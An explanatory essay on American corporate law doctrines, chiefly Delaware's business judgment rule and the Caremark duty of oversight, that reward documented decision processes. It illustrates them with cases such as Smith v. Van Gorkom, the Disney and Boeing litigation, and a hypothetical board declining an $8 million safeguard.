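# Legal doctrines that reward documented decision processes

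## How law can judge a decision by the way it was made

Several legal doctrines judge a decision mainly by how people reached it, and much less by whether it was right. The best known is the business judgment rule of American corporate law, a presumption that keeps courts from reviewing the merits of what informed and disinterested directors decide. The board's duty of oversight works similarly, as does the standard of reasonable care in negligence, though more weakly. Judges review a decision years later and have to reconstruct the process largely from documents, so a written record can be very valuable to the people who kept it. It is less clear whether keeping a record benefits them when the deliberation behind it was thin. This question now concerns AI developers too, whose directors and managers decide how much to spend to guard against rare but severe accidents. Most of the relevant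 law is American, especially that of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated.

### Process, record, decision and outcome

A fictional company can add a safeguard to its plant for $8 million. To keep the sums simple, assume the safeguard would certainly prevent an accident. A staff memo puts the chance of an accident at 2% and the loss at $300 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $6 million, the average loss if the company took the same risk many times. That is less than the price of the safeguard, so the board declines it without asking where the 2% came from. A careful review would have found a 5% chance and an expected loss of $15 million, nearly twice the safeguard's price. The expected loss equals the price at a chance of about 2.7%, so even a small error in the memo could reverse the choice.

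Whether the accident happens is a poor guide to whether the board decided well. At the true chance of 5%, declining was the wrong choice, but no accident will follow nineteen times in twenty. Had the memo been right, declining would have been sensible, and the company would still have lost $300 million one time in fifty. Eisenberg (2004), in *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law*, compares a board that suffers such a loss after a sensible decision to a weather forecaster who correctly gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. Neither made a mistake, and the result fell on the "unlucky tail" of the distribution.

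The decision is the choice to decline, and it was a poor one given what the board knew or could reasonably have learned beforehand. The process is everything that led up to it, including who made the estimate, whether anyone tested it, what the directors read and how long they talked. Good process and good decisions usually go together, but a board can guess right without taking care, or weigh good evidence badly after a diligent process.

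That leaves the record, meaning the minutes, presentations and reports that survive. Judges know that it may not reflect how carefully directors worked. Directors might question the memo's author for an hour and leave one line in the minutes, or approve the memo in five minutes and leave four pages. *Auerbach v Bennett* (Jones, 1979), a ruling of New York's highest court, concerned a telephone company whose audit committee had found evidence of bribes and kickbacks of perhaps more than $11 million. Three directors who had joined the board after the payments decided that the company should not pursue the colleagues whom shareholders had sued. The court would not review that decision, but it did examine how the three had reached it. They had hired outside lawyers, read the testimony of ten officers and employees, and interviewed the directors who took part in the payments. The court found nothing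 wrong with this process, but Jones added that an inquiry so "pro forma or halfhearted" that it amounted to a sham would get no protection.

Process and decision together give four possible boards, all facing the same true risk of 5%.

| | Sound decision | Poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The board orders a careful review, learns that the chance is 5% and buys the safeguard. | The board orders the same review, learns that the chance is 5%, debates it at length and still declines. |
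| **Poor process** | The board never questions the 2% but buys the safeguard anyway, because a competitor has one. | The board never questions the 2% and declines. |

The board in the example belongs at the bottom right. The board at the bottom left will rarely end up in court, because its safeguard prevents the accident that would have led to a lawsuit. The diligent board that declines the safeguard shows how the doctrines differ, since a court that looks only at process will excuse it, while a court that looks at the quality of the choice may not. Any of the four boards might have a long or short written record of its decision. Later sections explain how each doctrine applies to these boards.

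### The duties and the lawsuit

Shareholders elect directors, and the directors supervise the officers who run the business. In return for that power, directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule and Varying Standards of Judicial Review* (Warren and Aronstam, 2007) describes the duty of care as a requirement that directors inform themselves, before they act, of all the material facts they can reasonably obtain. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. Delaware law also treats good faith as part of loyalty, so a director who knowingly neglects the job breaches the duty of loyalty even if she gains nothing by it.

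Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Gross negligence is a much worse lapse, close to recklessness, and in Delaware a director breaches the duty of care only by being grossly negligent. Bad faith differs in kind from both because it depends on what the director knew. In a 2009 ruling on the directors of the bank Citigroup, a Delaware court repeated the standard examples of bad faith: acting for some purpose other than the company's good, intending to break the law, or deliberately failing to act in the face of a known duty. An article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, describes the last of these as gross negligence plus actual knowledge that the conduct was grossly negligent.

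In the example, a board that read the memo but failed to ask about the 2% was perhaps negligent. A board that took on a possible $300 million loss without reading anything might be grossly negligent. Bad faith would require something like directors who knew that nobody had measured the risk and that finding out was their job, and chose not to. These distinctions can determine whether directors owe large damages, because Delaware lets a company adopt an exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care but not of the duty of loyalty. Citigroup had one. To win damages from the directors of such a company, shareholders who cannot point to a conflict of interest have to show what was in the directors' minds.

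Shareholders also have to get into court. When a board's mistake costs the company money, the company is the injured party, and the board normally decides whether it sues. Because directors seldom choose to sue themselves, the law allows a shareholder to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The shareholder must first demand that the board sue or explain why a demand would be futile. Most argue futility, according to Warren and Aronstam, because making a demand amounts to conceding that most of the board is independent.

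Directors usually respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before trial. The judge assumes that the shareholder's properly stated facts are true and considers whether they would be enough for the case to continue. Fairly general allegations are enough at this stage in most lawsuits, but a Delaware derivative suit needs detailed facts showing why the board could not be trusted with the decision to sue. The burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, also favors the directors. It begins with the shareholder because the business judgment rule presumes that directors acted properly. Citigroup's shareholders blamed its board for the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The court dismissed all but one of their claims, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) reported, without a trial on what the directors had known.

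A shareholder at this stage often has little evidence except documents the company itself produced. Chief Judge Cooke dissented from Jones in *Auerbach* on this ground. The majority had refused the shareholder access to the committee's evidence because he had brought no facts against the committee. Cooke called this a "Catch-22", since he thought such facts would come out only after the shareholder had access.

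### What directors ought to do and what courts enforce

A standard of conduct states how a person should act. A standard of review is the test a court applies when it decides whether to impose liability. In *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, Eisenberg (1993) examined how and why the two differ in corporate law. In most of life they coincide, and people rarely notice the distinction. A driver should drive carefully, and a court that hears a claim against her decides whether she drove carefully. Eisenberg notes that if she makes an unreasonable decision to overtake, she is liable no matter how conscientiously she reached it.

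Directors get different treatment. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template statute that many states follow, sets out how directors should inform themselves and pay attention, but its official comment adds that the section describes expected performance and does not deal directly with liability. A Delaware court went further in a 2013 case about the sale of Trados, a software company, stating that the standard of review is always more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct. *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) calls this divergence "ostensible" and, in its full title, an error of Eisenberg's. But Delaware's judges now use the distinction to explain their rulings, so anyone predicting those rulings has to take it into account. One consequence, according to the legal casebook publisher H2O, is that some bad acts go unpunished. The board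 that approved the 2% with little scrutiny fell short of what directors ought to do, but a court may still not hold it liable.

In *The Business Judgment Rule in Overview*, Manning drew on some fifteen years of sitting on corporate boards to argue that negligence law fits directors badly. A driver has a clear task and a court can examine a single act, whereas a director's work is continuous and part-time. It consists of watching and probing, and even a conscientious director will miss many things. She will look careless if a court considers only one thing she missed. Manning thought that, to be fair to her, a court might have to consider her general diligence, though nobody would excuse a driver's crash because she had driven well all year.

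Eisenberg adds that, within the standard of review itself, courts review the quality of a director's decision very lightly and the process behind it more strictly. His reasons are that insisting on a proper inquiry does not discourage anyone from taking a sensible risk, and that courts give directors wide discretion on the premise that they will use it after careful inquiry.

### Why courts prefer to look at process

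The usual justification begins with what courts are competent to judge. Jones wrote in *Auerbach* that courts are "ill equipped" to evaluate business judgments, but that they have long experience of how to investigate facts and can judge an investigation better than directors can. Allen (1996), then the chief judge of Delaware's main trial court for corporate disputes, the Court of Chancery, went further in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. In his view, a court can never properly decide whether directors met their duty of care by the content of their decision, apart from the good faith or rationality of the process. He argued that otherwise "ill-equipped judges or juries" would second-guess directors, and investors would lose in the long run.

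This argument is not entirely convincing as a claim about judges' abilities. The Court of Chancery sits without juries and specializes in corporate law, and courts rule on surgery and bridge design with the help of expert witnesses. A better version of the argument is that courts lack a standard for judging business decisions. Eisenberg observes that doctors can often defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice, while directors seldom can, because almost every business decision is unique. That is true of a merger or a new product line, but less true of a safeguard, for which engineers may well have an accepted practice.

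Allen's second argument was about consent. Shareholders choose their directors, and if they wanted better judgment, they should have elected other people. He quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had declined to hold an inexperienced director liable in an earlier case: "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?"

The Delaware courts cited hindsight in the Citigroup case as one reason why they cannot properly tell a "right" business decision from a "wrong" one. Hamermesh, Jacobs and Strine (2021), two of them former Delaware judges, write in *Optimizing the World's Leading Corporate Law* that the business judgment rule exists to keep judges from giving in to hindsight. Peters, in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was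 careless. Eisenberg describes an experiment in which 112 anaesthesiologists each reviewed 21 case files. Each file had two versions with the same patient and the same treatment, but one described the patient's injury as temporary and the other as permanent. When the injury was permanent, ratings of the identical care shifted by 30 percent. This is strong evidence that outcomes affect expert judgment, though by Peters's definitions it looks more like outcome bias, since both versions ended badly and only the severity differed. It also casts doubt on the idea that judging process solves the problem, because the anaesthesiologists were rating how well a colleague had done the work and knowing the result still swayed them.

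The last reason is to avoid deterring useful risks, which Eisenberg illustrates with a company that can put $1 million into either of two projects. Project X has a 75% chance of gaining $2 million and a 25% chance of losing the investment, for an expected gain of $1.25 million. Project Y has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and a 10% chance of breaking even, for an expected gain of $900,000. Shareholders should want X because they can spread their money over many companies. Directors who feared liability for losses would choose Y, because nobody sues a board for taking too little risk. When Eisenberg wrote, outside directors of public companies earned about $40,000 to $50,000 a year, and a judgment against them could be for millions.

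This reasoning holds up well for an ordinary investment, where the people who bear the loss also stood to share the gain. It is weaker for the safeguard, because declining it was both the riskier choice and the one with the lower expected value. Shielding the board from liability for that decision benefits shareholders only if the same protection encourages enough good risks elsewhere. If part of the $300 million would fall on people living near the plant, neither Allen's argument from consent nor Eisenberg's from diversification covers them, because they did not elect the board and have no portfolio in which to spread the loss. Their claims come under the law of negligence, where the driver's standard is the starting point.

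## The business judgment rule

In Delaware, the business judgment rule applies only when directors have made a decision. The court then presumes that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was in the company's interest. The rule does not cover directors who never considered a matter, and shareholders who complain of that kind of neglect usually need to bring an oversight claim.

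A shareholder who challenges a board's decision has to rebut the business judgment rule's presumption in the board's favor. Under the Delaware courts' Walt Disney Company opinion (2006), the shareholder can do this by showing that the directors breached their duty of loyalty, acted in bad faith, or were grossly negligent in gathering and considering information. A board also loses the rule's protection if its decision had no rational business purpose.

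Directors can still win after a shareholder rebuts the business judgment rule's presumption, but they then bear the burden of proving that the transaction was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court divided fairness into fair price and fair dealing, which covers a deal's timing, negotiation, disclosure and approval. At this stage, judges examine the substance of the decision, using valuations and expert witnesses.

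A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption loses unless the transaction was waste, an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could think the company received adequate value. Paying $8 million for a safeguard that plainly did not work might be waste, but paying too much for one that worked would not be. Waste claims hardly ever succeed, but together with the requirement of a rational purpose, they mean that the rule never completely prevents courts from reviewing the substance of a decision.

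### A two-hour meeting

Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, teaching materials that reprint the main opinions, describes *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) as the only case in which Delaware's judges have held directors liable in damages for carelessness alone, without a conflict of interest. The company, Trans Union, leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching mandatory retirement at 65 and thought a sale might solve the tax problem.

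Van Gorkom settled on a price of $55 a share without consulting his board. He asked the company's controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the purchase price could repay the debt from Trans Union's cash flow within about five years. The answer showed roughly what a buyer could afford, not what the company was worth. On September 13, 1980, he took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover investor he knew socially. Pritzker offered $55 within days and wanted an answer by Sunday evening, September 21.

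The board met at noon on the Saturday, and most directors did not know what the meeting was for. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes about a merger agreement he had not read, and copies arrived too late for anyone to study them. The directors had no written summary or valuation, and Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bankers. Almost all the senior managers opposed the offer, which most of them had learned of an hour earlier. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told the board that a fair price could be as low as $55, but that this was "at the beginning of the range", and nobody asked him why. After about two hours the directors approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting.

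The deal was not obviously bad. The price valued Trans Union at $690 million and was 48% above the shares' last closing price and 39% above their highest price in the previous six months. Holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the merger, and holders of 7.25% voted against it. The trial judge ruled for the directors, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that ruling three to two and held that the directors had been grossly negligent.

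Justice Horsey, for the majority, gave the premium little weight because the directors themselves believed that the stock market undervalued Trans Union, so a comparison with the market price could not show whether $55 was enough. He did not insist on an outside valuation, and said that the company's own staff might have supplied what the board needed. But no director had asked Romans for a valuation or asked to see his study. Horsey reasoned that if they had questioned him, Romans would have told them that his figures were rough and tested only whether a buyer could finance the purchase.

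The lack of documents also weakened the directors' testimony that they had approved the sale on condition that Trans Union could accept a better offer, which would have let the market test the price. The minutes did not mention this condition. The defendants never produced the original agreement, and the lawyer who had advised the board did not testify, so the court inferred that neither would have helped them. In a footnote, Horsey wrote that a board need not read every contract it approves, but does need "some credible contemporary evidence" that the directors knew what they were doing.

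A fuller record made later did not protect the directors. In January 1981, after shareholders had sued, the board met again, and the minutes record a discussion "at great length" of everything that had happened since September. By then Trans Union could not back out of its agreement with Pritzker without risking a suit for breach of contract, and two of the three options the lawyers gave the directors were not legally open to them. The court accepted that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it in time, but this board was no longer free to change its decision.

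Justices McNeilly and Christie dissented, and McNeilly compared the majority opinion to "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". The five inside directors had worked for Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and the outside directors had a combined 78 years of experience as chief executives. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July and an eighteen-month study by the Boston Consulting Group in August. Salomon Brothers, an investment bank that the board hired after the announcement, approached more than 150 companies, and none made a firm offer above $55.

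McNeilly was right that these directors knew the business well, but it is less clear that this helped them judge the price, since neither study was a valuation and nobody mentioned either at the meeting. The search for other buyers is also weaker evidence than it looks. The buyout firm KKR offered $60 in December but withdrew within hours, after a key executive dropped out of its group. General Electric's credit arm was willing to pay $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed more time, which he refused to give.

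The court sent the case back for a judge to determine what the shares had been worth and award damages for any amount above $55 a share. The shareholders in the suit owned about 12.7 million shares, so each dollar above $55 would have cost the directors about $12.7 million. The parties settled for $23.5 million, or about $1.85 a share. Insurance covered roughly $10 million, and the Pritzker side paid most of the rest. Spamann (2015) points out in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?* that the parties settled before the court assessed damages, so no judge ever found that the shareholders had lost anything.

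The ruling departed from a 1974 case about a similarly hurried sale, of oil and gas assets worth $480 million, in which the Court of Chancery said that the ultimate question was "not one of method, but of value". Thompson (2025), in *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law*, counts *Van Gorkom* among half a dozen decisions within 34 months that remade corporate law, and attributes them partly to new judges who were more willing to spell out directors' obligations. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review note on the case, predicted that boards would respond by formalizing how they made decisions, with proper notice of meetings and documents to support the business reasons. Many boards also began to buy fairness opinions, letters in which an investment bank declares a price fair.

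### Poor process, fair price

*Van Gorkom* left open what should happen when a careless board gets a good price anyway. Courts gave an answer in the litigation over Technicolor, a film-processing company. In 1982 Technicolor agreed to sell itself to a company controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman for $23 a share. Most of its directors knew little or nothing about the sale before the meeting where the board approved it, and nobody had seriously searched for other buyers.

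Chancellor Allen, who later wrote the *Caremark* opinion, was willing to assume that the directors had been grossly negligent, but he ruled for them because the shareholder who sued, Cinerama, had not shown that their negligence cost it anything. In a parallel case, the Court of Chancery had valued the shares at $21.60, less than Perelman paid, though the Supreme Court later reopened that valuation. Allen applied the ordinary rule of negligence law, under which a driver who looks away from the road but hits nobody owes no damages.

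In 1993 the Supreme Court rejected the requirement that Cinerama prove a loss. It held that a breach of the duty of care is enough to rebut the presumption, and that the directors then have to prove the deal was entirely fair. When Allen reconsidered the case, he found that they had. The chief executive had bargained hard, the company had good advisers, and the price was about twice what the shares had sold for some months earlier. The Supreme Court affirmed that result in 1995.

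Careless directors can escape liability if they prove that their decision was good. Technicolor's directors did so, but only after years of litigation. They were in a similar position to the board that never questioned the 2% but bought the safeguard because a competitor had one. Unlike an accident that never happens, however, a merger at a high price can still attract a lawsuit.

### The Disney case

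In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a founder of Hollywood's leading talent agency, as its president. It dismissed him without cause fourteen months later, which entitled him under his contract to about $130 million. About $38.5 million of that was cash. It covered four remaining years of salary at $1 million a year and bonuses at $7.5 million a year, plus a $10 million fee, for a total of $44 million before Disney discounted the future payments. The other $91.5 million or so was the value of options on three million shares, which he could now exercise immediately.

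Shareholders sued, and their first complaint reached the Supreme Court as *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). They argued that the board had failed to exercise "substantive due care", meaning that the contract itself was too careless a bargain. The court replied that the business judgment rule has no such concept and held, in a sentence Spamann quotes, that "due care in the decisionmaking context is process due care only". Judges do not weigh directors' judgments or even decide whether they were reasonable, although a truly irrational decision falls outside the rule, either as waste or as a sign of bad faith. After *Brehm*, a shareholder could argue that Disney's directors did not know how much the severance might cost, but could not win by arguing that it was too much.

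Disney's shareholders were allowed to plead their case again, this time with facts from the company's own records. In 2003 the Delaware Courts ruled that these facts, if true, justified a full examination of the evidence. After a 37-day trial, the judge ruled for the directors in a 174-page opinion. According to Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* (2005), he thought the board had fallen "significantly short of the best practices" of corporate governance but held that the business judgment rule still protected it.

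The Supreme Court agreed in 2006, and Justice Jacobs described what the best practices would have been. Before or at its first meeting on September 26, 1995, every member of the compensation committee would have received a spreadsheet, prepared with the help of a pay expert, showing what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable situation, including a dismissal without cause in each of the contract's five years. The expert or a knowledgeable colleague would have explained the figures, and the spreadsheet would have become an exhibit to the minutes. In that case, Jacobs wrote, there would have been "no basis for litigation" over what the committee knew.

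The Delaware Courts opinion shows how far the actual record fell short. A term sheet attached to the minutes listed the cash payments and stated that the options would become exercisable at once. No attached document estimated the options' value, though they made up about 70% of the eventual payment. The judges relied instead on testimony, given about nine years later, that a committee member had prepared spreadsheets and explained them at the September meeting. They also noted that the committee had set Ovitz's options at 75% of earlier grants to two other executives, and that its members knew the value of those grants and could have scaled it down themselves.

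Law firms based advice on the passage. Perkins Coie recommended that compensation committees require a "tally sheet" of possible payments, and Potter Anderson's *Disney Affirmed* suggested that the court's description would help boards avoid lengthy judicial inquiry into controversial decisions. The missing spreadsheet would not have changed the judgment, which the directors won anyway, but it might have spared them a trial and two appeals.

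Disney's directors won and Trans Union's lost, for reasons that are harder to explain than the opinions suggest. The facts differed, since Disney's committee had estimates of what it was agreeing to pay and Trans Union's board had no valuation of any kind. But the Supreme Court also treated the trial judges differently. Both judges had found for the directors. In 1985 the justices reviewed the evidence themselves and overturned the Trans Union finding, while in 2006 they deferred to the Disney finding. Jacobs had co-written a critique of *Van Gorkom* with Allen and another Delaware judge, Leo Strine, four years before the Disney ruling. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would be unlikely to impose liability on Trans Union's facts today, because judges now apply the same doctrine more leniently.

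### Relying on other people

Directors cannot investigate everything themselves, so Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute fully protects them when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports by officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on outside advisers, if the advisers were chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believed the subject was within the advisers' expertise.

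Trans Union's directors relied on an earlier, narrower version of this provision. They lost because Van Gorkom was describing a document he had not read and Romans did not claim to have valued the company. Horsey accepted that an informal report can count, but it must concern the question before the board, and directors must rely on it in good faith and not blindly.

*Brehm* later set out how a shareholder can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert. She can show that the directors did not really rely on the expert, that they relied in bad faith, that they could not reasonably have thought the matter within the expert's competence, or that nobody took care in choosing the expert. She can also show that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised, or that the decision amounted to waste or fraud. Any of these is difficult to prove without knowing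 what the board and the expert told each other.

The provision rewards boards for getting competent advice, which is usually better than guessing, but it also makes it safer to accept that advice without much questioning. A director who adopts a reputable engineer's weak estimate has much the same protection as one who spends an hour testing it. The director risks losing that protection when the weakness is plain, or when the adviser has said, as Romans did, that the figure does not answer the question.

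### What exculpation leaves

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, and premiums for directors' liability insurance rose sharply. In 1986 Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which allows exculpation clauses in corporate charters. Shareholders must approve a clause added to an existing charter, and Open Casebook reports that such clauses are now standard. They cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law, unlawful dividends or improper personal benefits. A 2022 amendment allowed the clauses to protect officers too, but only against claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf. An officer whose grossly negligent estimate misled the board could therefore still owe damages in a derivative suit.

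Disney's shareholders tried to get round its exculpation clause by arguing that a breach of the duty of care took away the protection of the business judgment rule, so that the directors had to prove the contract fair. They did not seek damages for the breach itself. The Supreme Court found no breach, so it did not need to decide how far that argument could go. In *Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), it largely stopped shareholders from using the argument to seek damages. It held that, for each director sued, a shareholder must state a claim that the clause does not cover, even when the entire fairness test applies.

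After that, the duty of care gives directors few financial reasons to deliberate. A court can still block a merger that a board approved carelessly, but it has no transaction to block when a board declines to buy a safeguard. The larger threat is a finding of bad faith, which no clause can excuse. Deal Points (2006), a newsletter for merger lawyers, warned that a director found to have acted in bad faith would also lose the right to have the company cover her losses, and might lose her insurance. But to avoid such a finding, directors need only not knowingly neglect their job, which is a much lower standard than careful inquiry. They also have reason to protect their reputations and avoid a trial like Disney's.

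Texas lowered the standard further in May 2025, when it wrote the business judgment rule into its corporate statute. The law covers companies with shares listed on a national exchange and any others that opt in. A shareholder must rebut a presumption much like Delaware's and also prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. Gross negligence is not on that list, so a board that acted as Trans Union's did would not be liable, even without an exculpation clause in the company's charter.

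### What the rule is for

Scholars disagree about why courts should defer to directors, and their explanations give process very different weight. Bainbridge's *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (2004) argues that under the rule, courts decline to review a decision at all once they have checked a few preconditions, such as the absence of fraud and self-dealing. His main reason is that the power to review a decision is to some degree the power to make it, so regular review would transfer authority from boards to judges. He also shares Eisenberg's concern about deterring useful risks, and Spamann quotes his treatise on the danger of "erroneous second-guessing by judges". The abstention theory explains well why shareholders rarely win, but it accounts less well for *Van Gorkom*, where the judges examined in detail what the board had failed to ask at its meeting.

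Bratton and Sepe (2025) offer another reason for courts not to review the substance of a decision, which is that courts "lack a theory of value". If market prices reliably reflected true value, a judge could measure a deal against them. Because they do not, nobody can say with confidence whether a transaction was good, and a judge who tried would have to rely on expert testimony. This argument is persuasive for mergers, but Delaware courts do value companies whenever they apply the entire fairness test, as they did for Technicolor.

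Delaware's judges usually say that they review the process behind a decision because its substance is too difficult to judge. Lynn Stout has defended the focus on procedure as a way of changing how directors behave. Spamann doubts that courts are any better at judging process. A judge has to work out afterward which of countless pieces of information a busy director should have questioned, and when experience was enough to go on. A process also has many steps, and each is another chance for the court to find fault by mistake. The steps that look standard enough for a judge to check may have become standard only because boards thought that judges required them.

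Rosenberg, in *Galactic Stupidity and the Business Judgment Rule* (2007), argues that courts should keep some review of a decision's substance. The case for this is that deference assumes directors are trying to serve the company, and a sufficiently terrible decision is evidence that they were not. Delaware law already allows some of this review through the waste doctrine and the requirement of a rational purpose. The line is hard to draw because hindsight can make an unlucky decision look stupid.

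Spamann disputes the usual claim that liability would make directors too cautious. Suppose a director owns 0.1% of the company's stock and so loses money whenever the price falls, even if the board did nothing wrong. The company could replace the stock with cash, options on the same 0.1%, and damages equal to 0.1% of any fall in market value for which a court blames the board. If the court blamed the board for every fall, the director would be no worse off. If it sometimes recognized bad luck, she would have the same incentive to do well but bear less risk, so the shareholders could pay her less. Even an unreliable court's rulings therefore add useful information, as long as the damages are small and the company adjusts the rest of her pay.

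He objects to liability because obtaining that information is expensive. Lawyers and other outside expenses can exceed $10 million in a case like Disney's, and he thinks senior managers' time matters more. If a week of the chief executive's attention adds 0.1% to the value of a company worth $50 billion, a week of preparing testimony costs $50 million. Share prices already give a fairly good indication of how well directors are doing, for free. He concludes that a lawsuit over an ordinary decision at a public company is rarely worth its cost.

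This defense of the rule is more convincing than the argument from caution, partly because it also shows where the rule is weakest. Share prices cannot discipline a board over harm that falls on outsiders and never reaches the company's accounts. Spamann describes such harm as an extreme case of poor governance, where liability may be worth its cost, though he adds that this does not settle the question, since courts may be too unreliable there as well. The argument from caution also fits *Van Gorkom* badly. If those directors made any mistake about risk, it was to accept a guaranteed $55 a share when they could have held out for more.

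### The $8 million safeguard

Suppose the accident happens and shareholders bring a derivative suit against the board that turned down the safeguard. None of the directors stood to gain from declining it, and nothing suggests bad faith, so the shareholders would have to show gross negligence. Their best argument is that nobody asked where the 2% came from, just as nobody asked Romans about his range. But these directors had a written memo on the question they were deciding, and its author presented the figure as an estimate of the risk, whereas Romans had told his board that he was not offering a valuation. Section 141(e) lets directors rely on such a memo unless they had reason to distrust it, so a court would probably find ordinary negligence at most.

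Challenging the substance of the decision would not help the shareholders either. On the memo's figures, the company would have spent $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million, so declining had a rational purpose and was not waste. If a judge did find gross negligence, an exculpation clause would still rule out damages. A board that ordered a careful review, learned that the chance was 5% and still declined would normally be safe too, because under *Brehm* the court does not weigh its choice. A careful review followed by a purchase would have saved the company $7 million on average (the $15 million expected loss minus the safeguard's $8 million price), but it would have made almost no difference to what the directors themselves stood to pay.

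## The board's duty of oversight and the minutes that prove it

The business judgment rule covers decisions, but many corporate disasters do not begin with a board decision. Caremark International, a health care company, pleaded guilty to fraud in the 1990s over payments to doctors who sent it patients, and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its directors had never voted to pay for referrals, but shareholders sued them, arguing that they should have known what employees were doing and stopped it.

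In his 1996 Caremark opinion, Chancellor Allen agreed that directors must try to make sure this kind of information reaches them, but he made the duty very difficult to enforce. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires, and he called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on. The parties had already settled for compliance reforms and no money, and Allen approved those terms because he thought the claims were weak. Lawyers still call oversight claims Caremark claims.

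### No system, or no response

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The court held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, which left them unaware of problems that needed their attention. Failure-to-monitor claims usually rest on red flags, which are warnings that reached the directors and signaled illegality or serious harm so clearly that ignoring them implies bad faith.

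AmSouth's directors won. A report by the accounting firm KPMG described the bank's compliance staff, its training and its regular reports to the board. The court accepted the report as evidence of a reasonable system, even though the system had failed.

Judges kept dismissing almost all oversight claims before any evidence came in, according to Yim, Cohen and Weiden in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. More claims have survived in recent years, and an important early example was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had to follow food-safety regulations and that managers regularly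 briefed the board on operations. The court did not think either fact showed the board itself trying to monitor food safety, the company's most important legal risk.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the opinion in a later suit against Boeing's directors, summarized what the court had found missing at Blue Bell. No board committee dealt with food safety, managers had no set procedure for reporting on it, and the board had no schedule for discussing it. Before the deaths, managers received worrying reports, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they told the board. The board did hear some favorable news about food safety, but its meeting records gave no sign that it discussed the subject regularly.

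Much of that list concerns what the minutes left out. The case had not reached trial and the directors had not testified, so the court had no way of knowing whether they had regularly discussed listeria informally.

### Why carelessness is not enough

*Stone* made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation clauses do not protect directors from oversight claims. But shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. In a second Boeing case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) held that even gross negligence is not enough, and that directors are safe from an oversight claim as long as they thought they were doing a reasonable job for shareholders.

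There are good reasons to make oversight liability this hard to prove. Boeing employs more than 150,000 people, and in a company of that size somebody is usually breaking a rule. After a disaster, shareholders can nearly always find a report that looks like a warning in hindsight. If directors had to pay personally for every such report they underrated, sensible people might refuse to serve.

Because a director is liable only for knowingly disregarding a danger, one who does not understand the danger is protected. The duty to set up a reporting system limits this problem, since a board that arranges to learn nothing is acting in bad faith. But a board can still receive regular reports that never make the danger clear.

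Directors rarely admit that they knew they were neglecting their duties, so courts usually have to infer that knowledge. A board with no committee, no schedule and no reports on the company's most important risk probably did not try to oversee it. Having any of these makes the inference much weaker, so even a fairly modest structure can protect directors well.

### Business risk and legal risk

Delaware courts also distinguish between overlooking business risk, meaning the hazards of a lawful business, and overlooking legal risk, meaning the risk that the company is breaking the law. Zurn quotes a 2023 ruling that described business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white." The court that dismissed most of the claims against Citigroup's directors in 2009 warned that liability for failing to monitor business risk would bring back the hindsight review that the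 business judgment rule exists to prevent. Directors get no such deference over legal risk, because they have no discretion to break the law.

This holds even when breaking the law would be profitable. In a 2011 case, shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy alleged that its chief executive, who dominated the board, had flouted mine-safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs. The Court of Chancery thought it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith.

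The oversight claim against SolarWinds's directors failed. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in an update to the company's network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. After the attack came to light in December 2020, shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, although two of its committees were responsible for it. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company and that the committees had reported poorly to the board. It still dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

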